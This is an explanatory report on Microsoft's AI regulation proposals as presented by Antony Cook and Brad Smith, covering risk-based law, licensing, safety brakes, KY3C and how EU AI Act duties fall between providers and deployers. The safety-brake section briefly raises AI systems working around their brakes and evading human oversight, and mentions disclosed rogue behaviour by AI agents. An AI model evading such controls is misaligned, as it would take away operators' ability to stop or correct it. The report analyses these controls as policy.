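# Microsoft's positions on AI regulation as presented by Antony Cook

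## Antony Cook's role and his statements on AI law

Antony Cook, an Australian lawyer, is a corporate vice president and deputy general counsel at Microsoft. He leads its Customer and Partner Solutions group, which gives legal support to the staff who sell Microsoft's products to businesses and public bodies. From June 2023 to April 2024 he also spoke and wrote for the company on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Microsoft's main spokesman on the subject is Brad Smith, its president and vice chair, while Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, runs the office that sets the company's internal rules for AI. Many positions that appear under Cook's name came first from Smith or a company paper.

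In April 2024, Cook's group had more than 380 legal and government affairs staff in over 50 countries, according to a speaker biography, Delphi Economic Forum's *Antony Cook*. The World Justice Project, a rule-of-law organisation that lists Cook as a director, puts the team at 200 "legal professionals", which may exclude government affairs staff.

Cook began practising in Sydney in the mid-1990s, when deregulation was opening up the telecommunications business, and then worked on e-commerce for the law firm Freshfields in Hong Kong. He next joined BT LookSmart, a British Telecom joint venture whose search service relied on librarians to catalogue web pages. He then became a commercial lawyer for intellectual property and licensing at Microsoft, and later held posts in Istanbul, Dubai and Singapore before moving to headquarters in Redmond. According to Salemme's *Cook: "We are big supporters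 of the AI Act"*, he told the magazine Iberian Lawyer around the end of 2023 that he now split his time between broad policy questions and more traditional legal work.

Cook, a sales lawyer, speaks on regulation partly because of how Microsoft is organised and partly for commercial reasons. Microsoft's law department belongs to a larger division for corporate, external and legal affairs, which Smith oversees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle*. Lawyers and government affairs staff work together in that division. A bank or hospital that cannot show its regulator that an AI product is lawful will probably not buy it. Cook's own precedent is Microsoft's work on cloud computing, where the company spent years working with banks and their regulators so that the banks could move their systems and still meet their legal obligations. His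 statements on AI law come from the same line of work, and most address customers.

### The law and its vocabulary

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their own products. The usual example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft sold through its cloud in 2023. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann lists writing code, offering medical advice and generating images among the uses people can adapt such models for. Microsoft mostly calls them "foundation models" in its papers. Cook calls the most powerful ones "frontier models", the industry's term, while the company uses "highly capable models" in its policy papers.

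The European Union adopted the EU AI Act, its general law on AI, in 2024, and the Act entered into force that August, with its duties starting in stages, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. The Act bans a few uses, such as emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Fines run up to 7% of a company's global revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025).

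Most of those duties depend on whether a company is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. When an insurer's staff use Microsoft's assistant Copilot, Microsoft is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The provider has the main obligations, but the law firm A&O Shearman calls the line between the two thin, because a deployer can become a provider, for instance by putting its name on a high-risk system. The parties cannot settle their roles by contract. Stephenson Harwood (2024), another law firm, stresses that the classification depends on the facts. Many of Microsoft's customers therefore have an interest in the Act well beyond what they buy from Microsoft.

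### What Cook said, from June 2023 to April 2024

Smith spoke about AI law before Cook did. On 25 May 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), the policy paper on which most of its later statements on AI law are based. The same day, Fortune (2023) reported Smith's call for a new American agency for AI, with rules for advanced models similar to the safeguards banks use against fraud.

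On 8 June 2023, two weeks later, Cook announced three "AI Customer Commitments" on Microsoft's blog (2023): to share the company's lessons on responsible AI, to help customers' applications meet legal requirements through a new AI Assurance Program, and to support customers as they put their own systems in place. His main claim about governance was that the work would extend beyond technology companies and governments, because every organisation that creates or uses AI would need its own governance system. A reprint of Smith's foreword to the Blueprint contains nearly the same sentence but limits it to "advanced" AI systems. Cook also introduced customers to KY3C, Microsoft's name for duties to know one's cloud, customers and content, which extends the identity checks that banks must run. He promised that Microsoft would press governments for "effective and interoperable AI regulation". Interoperable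 rules fit together across borders, so a company that complies in one country does not have to start afresh in the next. Cook listed this lobbying as part of the AI Assurance Program, and so as a service to customers. He referred readers to the Blueprint and a presentation by Smith for the proposals themselves.

In autumn 2023, the trade magazine Technology Record interviewed Cook as the leader of the AI Assurance Program. Most of his answers repeated the June post, but he added new material when asked how quickly regulation would develop and how Microsoft would adapt. He gave no forecast and attributed policy work to others in the company. He cited "Brad Smith's May 2023 report" as the source for Microsoft's proposals and credited Crampton's Office of Responsible AI with helping to shape new laws. He also mentioned the voluntary code that the White House had issued in July.

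Around the end of 2023, Cook gave his first verdict on a particular law in an Iberian Lawyer interview headlined "We are big supporters of the AI Act". The interview appeared shortly after the EU's institutions had reached a first agreement on the Act and before they had adopted a final text. Salemme opens with Cook's first experience of ChatGPT, when he asked it for a software licence agreement and got a five-page draft within seconds. The headline is weak evidence of exactly what Cook supported, but an interview he gave a few months later makes his reasons clearer.

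In the winter of 2023–24, after Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November, Microsoft reissued its paper for British readers as *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*. Cook wrote a three-page chapter on helping British customers. He says that experts from several fields review Microsoft's systems for possible harms, engineers add filters or adjust the training data, and a small group of customers with well-defined uses may try a product before its wider release. The rest of the chapter closely follows the June post, including KY3C, but his list omits the earlier pledge to report on Microsoft's use of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In other chapters, Crampton answers questions about Microsoft's internal governance and Smith writes about what governments should do.

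Cook's fullest statement on law is a March 2024 interview with the Egyptian magazine Business Monthly, *AI's Impact On Daily Life With Antony Cook, Microsoft VP*. He argued that regulation should be risk-based, with resources and safeguards concentrated on the applications that could do the most harm. It should also be outcomes-focused, so that the law sets out what a company must achieve but not how, as well as adaptable and in line with international norms. He backed the risk-based framework of the EU AI Act, then a draft close to final adoption, and asked legislators to keep its clear list of well-defined high-risk uses and its list of specific prohibited ones. Such lists tell a company in advance whether a given use falls under the strict rules.

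He then offered governments the Blueprint's five points:

1. Adopt the AI safety frameworks that governments have begun to produce, and build on them.
2. Require safety brakes, meaning fail-safes that let people slow or stop a system, wherever AI controls critical infrastructure.
3. Write a broader body of law that follows the layers of the technology, from data centres through models to applications.
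4. Promote transparency, and give academics and the public access to AI.
5. Set up partnerships between government and business that use AI against the social problems the technology brings with it.

When the interviewer pressed him on what would happen if rich countries failed to agree, Cook pointed to aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common safety standards, so nobody has to refit an aircraft on its way from Cairo to Cape Town. He wanted a similar framework for AI, under which a system that one country certifies as safe could qualify as safe in another. In his previous answer, he had said that there was no single right approach and that each country must weigh its own values. Countries could do both by recognising one another's certificates while keeping different rules, but this would be harder for AI than for aviation. Aviation regulators largely agree on what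 makes an aircraft safe, while governments with different values may not agree on what makes an AI system safe. Cook did not explain how a certificate from one government would satisfy another.

Cook also made a request that is not among the five points. He said governments should remove obstacles to the use of public cloud services, and that this "requires the adoption of national cloud-first policies or regulations". Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of such services. Of the legal proposals in his statements, this one coincides most directly with the business his group supports.

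On 11 April 2024, Cook shared a stage at the Delphi Economic Forum in Greece with Constantinos Daskalakis, an MIT professor who heads the Greek government's advisory committee on AI. According to Capital.gr's news report *DEF IX* (2024), both men said that AI needed legislation, and Cook added that the legislation had to be balanced with innovation. The report paraphrases Cook in one sentence and includes no specific proposal from him.

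These are Cook's last publicly documented remarks on AI law. He was due to speak at a conference in Austria later that year, but his entry, European Forum Alpbach's *Anthony Cook*, has no topic or summary. A newer Delphi Economic Forum speaker page repeats his biography and the April 2024 session. All his known statements on the EU AI Act therefore predate its entry into force.

### Which positions are Cook's own

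Cook argued, with reasons, for risk-based and outcomes-focused law, using the first person plural to present this as Microsoft's view. He argued for international alignment in the same way, although Smith had taken up that theme in Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), nine months before the Egyptian interview. Cook returned most often to KY3C, which he discussed in the June post, the autumn interview and the British chapter. The comparison with banks was already part of Smith's campaign in May 2023, so Cook did not originate the idea, but he added a use for it. He spoke of applying KY3C together with customers inside the AI Assurance Program, whereas the company's policy papers treat it as a duty for governments to write into law.

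Safety brakes get one line from him, as the second of the five points, with no argument attached.

Cook's position on licensing is less clear. The Blueprint proposes that developers of highly capable models should need an official licence, and Microsoft repeats its support for "a licensing regime for highly capable models" in a list of company commitments a few pages after Cook's British chapter. Cook himself does not use the word in the blog post, the chapter, or the interviews with Technology Record and Business Monthly. He refers to the idea only indirectly, by pointing readers to the Blueprint, which he did three times, calling its contents "our proposals". When he listed the five points in March 2024, he left licensing out, although the Blueprint includes it under the third. He can fairly be counted as endorsing licensing as company policy, but how strongly he favours it is unclear.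 He may have left it out because few of Microsoft's customers, and few firms in Egypt, were going to train a model that needed a licence.

Cook is also not the source of the phrase "shared responsibility", which commonly stands for Microsoft's view that legal duties should follow what each company in the supply chain controls. The phrase appears in the British paper in a box beside Crampton's interview, as a principle of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft joined in 2020. The principle concerns the duty of technology companies and developers to think broadly about AI's effect on society. In the same volume, Smith asks for "a broadly shared sense of responsibility" between companies and governments. Neither passage divides legal duties between a supplier and its customer. Cook comes closest when he says that every organisation needs its own governance system, which means customers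 have work to do but does not specify which duties are theirs.

Others at Microsoft took over the questions that the Act raised once its duties began. Bloomberg Law reported that in January 2025, weeks before the first bans applied, Microsoft asked the EU to clarify how far developers must go to prevent their customers from breaking the rules. That month, Crampton wrote in a post, which the HKU SPACE AI Hub later copied, that Microsoft would meet its own obligations and help customers use the technology lawfully. According to Governance Intelligence's *Cross-party politics* (2025), C.J. Mahoney, a former US trade official, became Microsoft's general counsel in June 2025, in charge of the lawyers who support engineering, sales and marketing. The published descriptions of Cook's job are from 2024, so it is unclear whether the job changed under Mahoney.

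Smith has remained Microsoft's public voice. In July 2026, Fortune reported that he had criticized Washington for regulating AI without transparent rules (Nolan, 2026). That October, he told the BBC that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and he called for global rules with Britain in the lead (Constantin, 2026).

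## The rules Microsoft asks for: risk tiers, safety brakes and licences

In March 2024, Cook asked for risk-based, outcomes-focused and adaptable law but gave few examples. Smith (2023) had given some six months earlier in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He contrasted AI that makes consequential decisions about vulnerable people with AI that helps a listener find a new musician. A risk-based law would concentrate on the decisions about vulnerable people and require much less of the music service.

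Another of Smith's examples, mortgage lending, shows how outcomes-focused law works, although he used it to make a different point. An American bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages, whether a clerk or an AI system assesses the applicant. The bank can choose how to check that it complies, so if someone invents a better test for bias, it can adopt that test without waiting for a new statute. The approach only works if regulators can tell whether a company achieved the outcome. They can compare a bank's approval rates for different groups, but there is no agreed measure of whether a general-purpose model is safe.

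Cook told Business Monthly that governments would have to adjust their rules as they went along. He worried most about fragmented rules that keep countries from adopting AI, and he wanted African governments to take part in the international talks. His comparison with aviation closely follows Smith's testimony, in which Smith used the example of a flight from Brussels to New York as part of his case for licensing the most capable models. Cook did not mention licences, but his version requires something similar, because a government can only recognise a foreign certificate if someone has tested the system and issued one.

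### Three layers of technology, three kinds of law

Microsoft's more detailed proposals divide AI into layers and apply different law to each. OpenAI developed GPT-4, for example, on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. That data centre belongs to the infrastructure layer, and GPT-4 itself to the model layer. The application layer consists of the products people use, such as ChatGPT or a tool that a company builds for its staff by sending requests to GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud.

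For applications, Microsoft mostly wants governments to enforce the laws they already have. Whether a model is harmful can depend on the setting, and its effects on particular groups often can't be tested until it is built into a specific service. Governments would mainly need more expertise, such as staff at the US Food and Drug Administration who can judge how a company used AI in a clinical trial. Smith conceded that legislators wrote most of these laws before AI arrived, so regulators and courts will have to work out how they apply.

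Microsoft wants a new law for highly capable models, and a new agency to administer it, because it believes nobody can fully predict what these models will do. It says larger models had shown abilities that neither it nor others foresaw, and that despite rigorous testing it had sometimes learned their limits only after releasing them to some users. A law that regulates uses cannot help much with a use nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for licensing, but it stretches the idea of risk-based law, because Cook judges risk by what a particular application could do, whereas a licence depends on what a model is capable of before anyone applies it.

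### What a licence would require

The law would first have to define a highly capable model, and in the Blueprint Microsoft considers two ways to do it. A government could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so models that ought to need a licence would soon fall below the threshold. Alternatively, the government could list the capabilities that matter for safety and security and require a licence for any model that has them. Microsoft thinks this definition would last longer but needs more research. It suggests starting with computing power and moving to capabilities "in short order".

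A developer above the threshold would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities;
- have experts inside and outside the company test it before release;
- pass several checkpoints along the way;
- limit the release according to the risks that remain, and monitor the model afterwards.

These are mostly procedures, so a licence fits Cook's preference for outcomes less well than the mortgage example does. Procedures are hard to avoid as long as no one can measure the outcome directly.

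Microsoft also proposes licences for the data centres that run these models. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. It would share information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and might have to report computing use that looks like a large training run. This second licence is meant to make enforcement easier. As Microsoft points out, anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can easily move them to another country, while a building full of specialised chips is much easier for a regulator to find.

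### Safety brakes on an electricity grid

Licences depend on how capable a model is. Safety brakes depend on what an AI system controls, and Microsoft proposes them for critical infrastructure. Suppose a power company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand across a regional grid. Under Microsoft's proposal, this would happen in four steps:

1. The government decides which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggests systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. The grid controller qualifies, while the power company's customer service chatbot does not.
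2. The developer designs the brake into the system, which must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage if it misbehaves.
3. The power company tests and monitors the system. In his Senate testimony, Smith added that it should have to prove that it can operate the brake.
4. The system runs only in a licensed data centre, whose operator has a separate way to intervene if the first brake fails.

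Microsoft has been inconsistent about who is responsible for step two. In his foreword to the Blueprint, Smith said the operator, here the power company, should build the brake, but the chapter itself and his later testimony assign that job to the developer. Making the developer responsible is more practical, since a power company that buys an AI system usually cannot redesign it.

Microsoft's favourite precedent is the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting his own elevator's cable. But an elevator is safe once it stops, whereas if a power grid's controller stops, something else has to balance the grid within moments. None of the four steps requires a fallback, such as a backup system or a trained crew, which would matter as much as the brake.

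An AI system might also work around its brake. Microsoft raised this objection in 2023 and answered that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them unable to evade human oversight. That answer applied only to the models of the time. Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) reports that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have since started to disclose rogue or undesired behaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The data centre's separate brake is now the more important part of the proposal, because it does not rely on controls inside the application.

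Brakes and licences can apply separately. A frontier model that only drafts letters would need a licence but no brake. Under the Blueprint's criteria, a less capable but autonomous system that runs a city's water supply could need a brake even if its model needed no licence. In his testimony, Smith suggested that regulators start with highly capable systems, which would make the two requirements overlap more. The brake and licence proposals both rely on licensed data centres.

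### Who would have to know what

KY3C, the set of duties modelled on banks' customer checks, assigns further work to companies in all three layers.

| Duty | Who bears it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | Developers of highly capable models | Run the models only in licensed data centres |
| Know your customer | Cloud operators, and in some cases model developers and application providers | Identify who is using a powerful model, at least for sensitive uses |
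| Know your content | Organisations that use AI to produce images, video or audio | Label the material as AI-made or AI-altered, at least where it could do significant harm |

The customer duty is the least settled. The Blueprint assigns it to whichever company deals with the customer directly, but leaves open who should collect and keep the data. Smith placed the duty first on cloud operators and said developers might share it. The comparison with banks is also hard to apply fully, because banks watch transactions as well as check identities, and the equivalent for AI would be to watch what customers ask a model to do. Smith acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance KY3C against privacy and freedom of expression.

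The technology behind the content duty is more developed. Smith pointed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft founded with Adobe, the BBC and others to create ways to record where an image or video came from.

### From the Senate to the BBC

Microsoft's Blueprint, published in May 2023, endorsed a call for licences that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made to Congress the week before. That September, Smith supported a framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licences, audits and an independent oversight body. He called it "a strong and positive step" but said many important details remained to be worked out. He also backed replacing Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, with something better suited to AI.

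In June 2026, the United States still had no licensing law for AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, reports that the Commerce Department instead used export-control law that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions soon eased. An executive order that June had set up voluntary reviews before release and expressly avoided formal licensing, but critics said the administration's policy resembled a licensing regime without a law behind it.

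Smith told Fortune in July that the government had been right to act on the risk but "only had one regulatory tool it could use". He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said businesses could not plan under it. He also said frontier models need assessment before release. The government had not published its criteria for choosing trusted partners or said which models it would vet next, and it had put two competing companies through different processes within weeks. The episode supports the case Smith made for licensing in 2023, because a licensing law would at least have had to set out who decides and on what grounds. Smith also had a commercial concern that foreign customers will not buy American AI services if they fear losing access to them.

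Smith's position was less consistent on other subjects. Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, reports that Smith told a summit in India in February 2026 that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work. This does not strictly contradict his call for licences, which covers different risks. But the Blueprint had warned against relying on companies' good judgment and self-restraint for highly capable models, and it is not obvious why self-restraint would work better for child safety.

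By October, Smith was asking for binding rules. *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considered voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. He had three measures in mind: a safety brake, a legal duty to report incidents, and approval of frontier models by government evaluators before release. He called the last the biggest and most important. Constantin describes it once as something Smith wants and once as a question he raised, while Reuters reports that he called for independent evaluators who can vet new developments. Two days after the BBC interview came out, he told reporters in Dublin that governments and industry must "act with urgency", according to AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

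Much of this repeats Microsoft's 2023 proposals. The brake still has two parts, one with the company that runs the model and one in the cloud, but Smith now wants it on autonomous devices as well as critical infrastructure. Approval before release would in effect be a licence. The clearest addition is the duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. The 2023 proposals had developers share important safety information with their regulator, but that information might not have reached the people harmed.

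Smith also now has an evaluator in mind, Britain's AI Security Institute, which did not exist when Microsoft published the Blueprint. He considers it the best in the world at testing AI models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the company's work on the science of evaluation with the British institute and its American, Australian and Singaporean counterparts. But as Reuters notes, the British institute sees models before release only because developers have agreed to show them. It would need a new law to block a release. Britain's AI minister has said only that the government would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient.

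### Objections to licensing

Licensing could protect the companies that are already ahead. Outside testing and repeated checkpoints take money and time that newcomers can less easily spare. Established companies may also shape the rules, and Microsoft has offered to help governments define the threshold and the requirements. Reuters reports a similar suspicion that executives of companies that want AI development to slow down may favour rules that "preserve the lead of their firms".

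Microsoft's best reply is that it wants licences for only a few models at the frontier. A company that can pay to train one can probably pay to have it tested. The events of June 2026 also suggest that newcomers do not necessarily benefit from having no licensing law. When officials choose trusted partners by undisclosed criteria, companies with good connections in Washington are likely to do best.

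That reply holds only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive to build. As training becomes more efficient, smaller companies will be able to build models as capable as today's best. A threshold based on computing power would then miss some dangerous models, while one based on capabilities would cover more and more small developers. Microsoft wants licences to cover the dangerous models but very few models overall, and it may not be able to have both for long.

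The difficulty is greatest for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. The developer then cannot keep the model inside licensed data centres or know who is using it. Smith told the Senate that the effect on open-source models needed serious thought, but he proposed no solution. Supporters of licensing can answer that most open models would fall below the threshold, and that a release nobody can reverse deserves more checking beforehand. That is a good argument for testing models before release, but it does not make the licence's other requirements workable. Unless lawmakers wrote an exception, the rules on data centres would in effect ban open release above the threshold, and Microsoft should say so.

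Regulators may also be unable to judge which models are dangerous. Microsoft says its own testing before release sometimes missed what its models could do, which weakens its case on this point. The company has moved towards the capability-based approach it recommended. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes tracking specific high-risk capabilities and modelling how each could cause harm, to guide testing. That makes a legal definition more plausible than it was in 2023, although a company can revise its own list more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. Because tests will still miss things, monitoring after release is at least as important as the initial approval.

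The data-centre licence raises the most direct conflict of interest, because Microsoft rents out the kind of data centre that developers of highly capable models would have to use. Microsoft answers that nobody would have to rent from a large cloud company, since a developer or a power company could build its own facility and qualify for a licence. It also expects developers to have several licensed suppliers to choose from. The proposal's wording allows for this, but few power companies could meet the security standards as cheaply as Microsoft, so many would probably rent.

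Ownership also matters for the reporting duty, because Microsoft offers its own AI models and, as a licensed operator, might have to watch for large training runs by competing developers. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting what operators may do with the information, but the Blueprint's chapter on data centres proposes no such limit.

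## How duties are split between Microsoft and its customers

Cook said in June 2023 that every organisation that creates or uses AI will need its own governance system. In practice, someone in each organisation has to decide which uses of AI to allow, check a system before staff rely on it and answer for the results. This view suits a company that sells AI, because it leaves part of the work with the buyer. It also gives buyers a reason to want help, which Cook offered in the three AI Customer Commitments.

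### What Microsoft promised in 2023

The first commitment was to share what Microsoft had learned from the nearly 350 engineers, lawyers and policy experts working on responsible AI at the company. Microsoft would publish its internal Responsible AI Standard, along with the template its teams use to assess a system's impact and parts of its staff training. It also promised that a team of legal and regulatory experts in different regions, and the consulting firms PwC and EY, would help customers set up their own systems.

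The remaining commitment, the AI Assurance Program, came closest to a legal service. It had four parts:

- Support with regulators: Microsoft would help customers deal with the authorities that supervise them, as it had done for banks that moved to the cloud. Cook included KY3C here.
- Attestation: Microsoft would state formally how it applies the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI.
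- Customer councils: customers would meet to tell Microsoft which products and tools would help them comply.
- Regulatory advocacy: Microsoft would press governments for interoperable rules.

It is odd for Microsoft to offer lobbying as a customer service, because when a law divides duties between a supplier and its customers, any work that Microsoft avoids is likely to fall to them. Most customers probably want interoperable rules, but Cook did not explain how Microsoft would represent those who wanted it to do more, and he described the councils as a source of advice on products.

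Redmond Magazine (2023) wrote that the commitments appeared to be general statements of principle. That was fair, since Cook set no deadlines and gave customers no way to tell whether Microsoft had met the commitments.

It is unclear what the Assurance Program delivered after 2023, because Microsoft does not appear to have published any results under that name, such as how many customers it helped or whether their regulators were satisfied. When Crampton wrote about the EU AI Act in January 2025, she linked the company's help for customers to the three commitments but did not mention the program. Microsoft has since described quarterly updates on regulation and a Compliance AI Advisory Board, through which selected customers can talk to Microsoft engineers. The board resembles the customer councils, but Microsoft prioritizes customers based on their progress in adopting Copilot.

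### A legal risk that Microsoft took on

Microsoft's promise on copyright was much more concrete. Generative AI models learn from huge collections of text and images, and their output can resemble a protected work, so customers worried that copyright owners would sue them. In September 2023, Smith and Nowbar (2023) promised in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* that Microsoft would defend business customers against copyright lawsuits over their use of Copilot or its output, and pay any judgment or settlement. UC Today quotes them as saying Microsoft would "assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved".

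The promise took effect that October. In November, Microsoft renamed it the Customer Copyright Commitment and extended it to the Azure OpenAI Service, which customers use to build applications on OpenAI's models.

Cook told Technology Record that the promise holds only if the customer has used the guardrails and content filters that Microsoft builds into its products. Customers also must not try to generate infringing material, which includes giving Copilot input that they have no right to use. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that advises the company's customers, quoted an analyst who thought this clause might act as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. The worry is reasonable, because an employee who pastes a supplier's report into Copilot may not know whether the employer has the right to use it that way.

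Still, the conditions make sense in principle. Microsoft designs the filters, while the customer decides whether to leave them on and what its staff type in, so each side bears the risk that it can do most to reduce. Microsoft can also spread the cost of a few lawsuits over many customers. But the commitment is narrow, and would not cover a customer's fine under the EU AI Act or compensation for a job applicant whom an AI system had wrongly rejected.

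### Three roles under the EU AI Act

The Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and meet their own obligations. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risks.

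The provider of a high-risk system has the most duties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, covers duties on risk management, data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing also lists a quality management system and the CE mark, which declares that a product conforms to EU rules.

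Deployers have fewer duties than providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. Some deployers seem unaware of these duties. A consultant writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, often hears that compliance is "the vendor's job".

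These deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a company that uses Copilot to tidy up meeting notes has none of them. The Act's rule on AI literacy comes closer to Cook's premise because it covers all providers and deployers. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened that rule in July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. A full governance system is sensible for many of Microsoft's customers, but the Act does not require them to have one.

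The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has these dates:

- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, with enforcement a year later.
- 2 December 2027: the rules will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
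- 2 August 2028: the rules will apply to high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

The EU's stated reason was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and certify AI systems. Companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew exactly what they had to do.

### A hiring tool, from model to employer

Suppose a retailer screens job applicants with a tool that ranks their CVs. The retailer bought the tool from a small software company, which built it on a model supplied through Microsoft's cloud. This is a high-risk use, and the duties are split as follows.

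| Company | Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Provider of the model, if it developed the model | Document the model and explain its capabilities and limits to the software company | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Software company | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, test the tool's accuracy, write the instructions and monitor the tool after sale | From 2 December 2027 |
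| Retailer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the rankings and keep the logs | From 2 December 2027 |

The retailer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it used such a system on its staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it would have to tell them and their representatives first.

Microsoft's role depends on whose model the tool uses. Its cloud offers models from other developers, and if the tool runs on one of OpenAI's, OpenAI is the model's provider and Microsoft is an intermediary. Schnurr points out that a company in this position may not have full information about the model. Microsoft would still have duties under the European Commission's *Article 25*. Anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information,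 technical access and other help the supplier will give. In this example, the agreement is between Microsoft and the software company, and the retailer has no part in it.

Suppose the tool starts to rank women lower than equally qualified men. Once the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the retailer must stop using it and inform the software company and the regulator. The software company then has to find the cause, which could be the retailer's old hiring records, the changes the software company made to the model, or the model itself. If the cause is the model itself, the software company needs help from Microsoft, and how much it gets will depend largely on their written agreement.

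### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, the retailer could also become a provider, with the longer list of duties, if it substantially modifies the tool or puts its own name on it. In the second case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

A customer is more likely to become a provider by accident when it changes what a system is for. If the retailer's recruiters start using Copilot, a general assistant, to rank applicants, the retailer has probably turned it into a high-risk system and become its provider. Microsoft would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate with the retailer. Since July 2026, the European Commission's text has specified that cooperation includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing.

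Microsoft would not have to provide this help, however, if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the retailer with a provider's duties and no right to this help. Schnurr would also let companies that supply components rule out high-risk uses, except where their marketing or conduct shows that they accepted such a use. A similar limit would make sense here, because a supplier should not be able to advertise an assistant to recruiters and exclude recruitment in its terms of use.

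A retailer that builds its own hiring tool on a model from Microsoft's cloud is both provider and deployer, even if it never sells the tool. The definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes an organisation that puts a system into service under its own name.

Customers who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) also worried that they might become providers of a general-purpose model and have to meet all the obligations in Article 53. In January 2025, Crampton called this a key question for the coming months. The European Commission issued guidance that July, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that fine-tune a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on past job applications will therefore rarely take on the model provider's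 duties, though it may still be the provider of the hiring system.

### What Microsoft does for these customers

Crampton's January 2025 post, which the HKU SPACE AI Hub copied, gave "shared responsibility" a legal meaning it lacked in Microsoft's British paper. She wrote that a supplier such as Microsoft must support business customers that build its tools into a high-risk system, and that Microsoft embraced this idea. The support she described was mostly documents and software. Microsoft had published 33 Transparency Notes since 2019 explaining what its AI services can and cannot do. It also sold or shared versions of its internal tools, including one for tracking compliance with different laws and one that its testers use to look for harmful behaviour.

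Crampton also pointed out that every customer agreement commits Microsoft to obey the laws that apply to Microsoft. That commitment does not cover the retailer's duties as a deployer, which remain the retailer's responsibility.

Some of Microsoft's preparations restrict what customers may do. The company changed its code of conduct for generative AI to forbid social scoring, which the Act bans, and began writing guidance to keep its sales staff from marketing general-purpose AI for banned uses. Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* adds that employees must consult a policy on restricted uses before developing or deploying an AI system. Microsoft also depends on its own suppliers. According to the same page, it is still working to make clear to customers which third-party models in its catalogue can mark their output as AI-generated.

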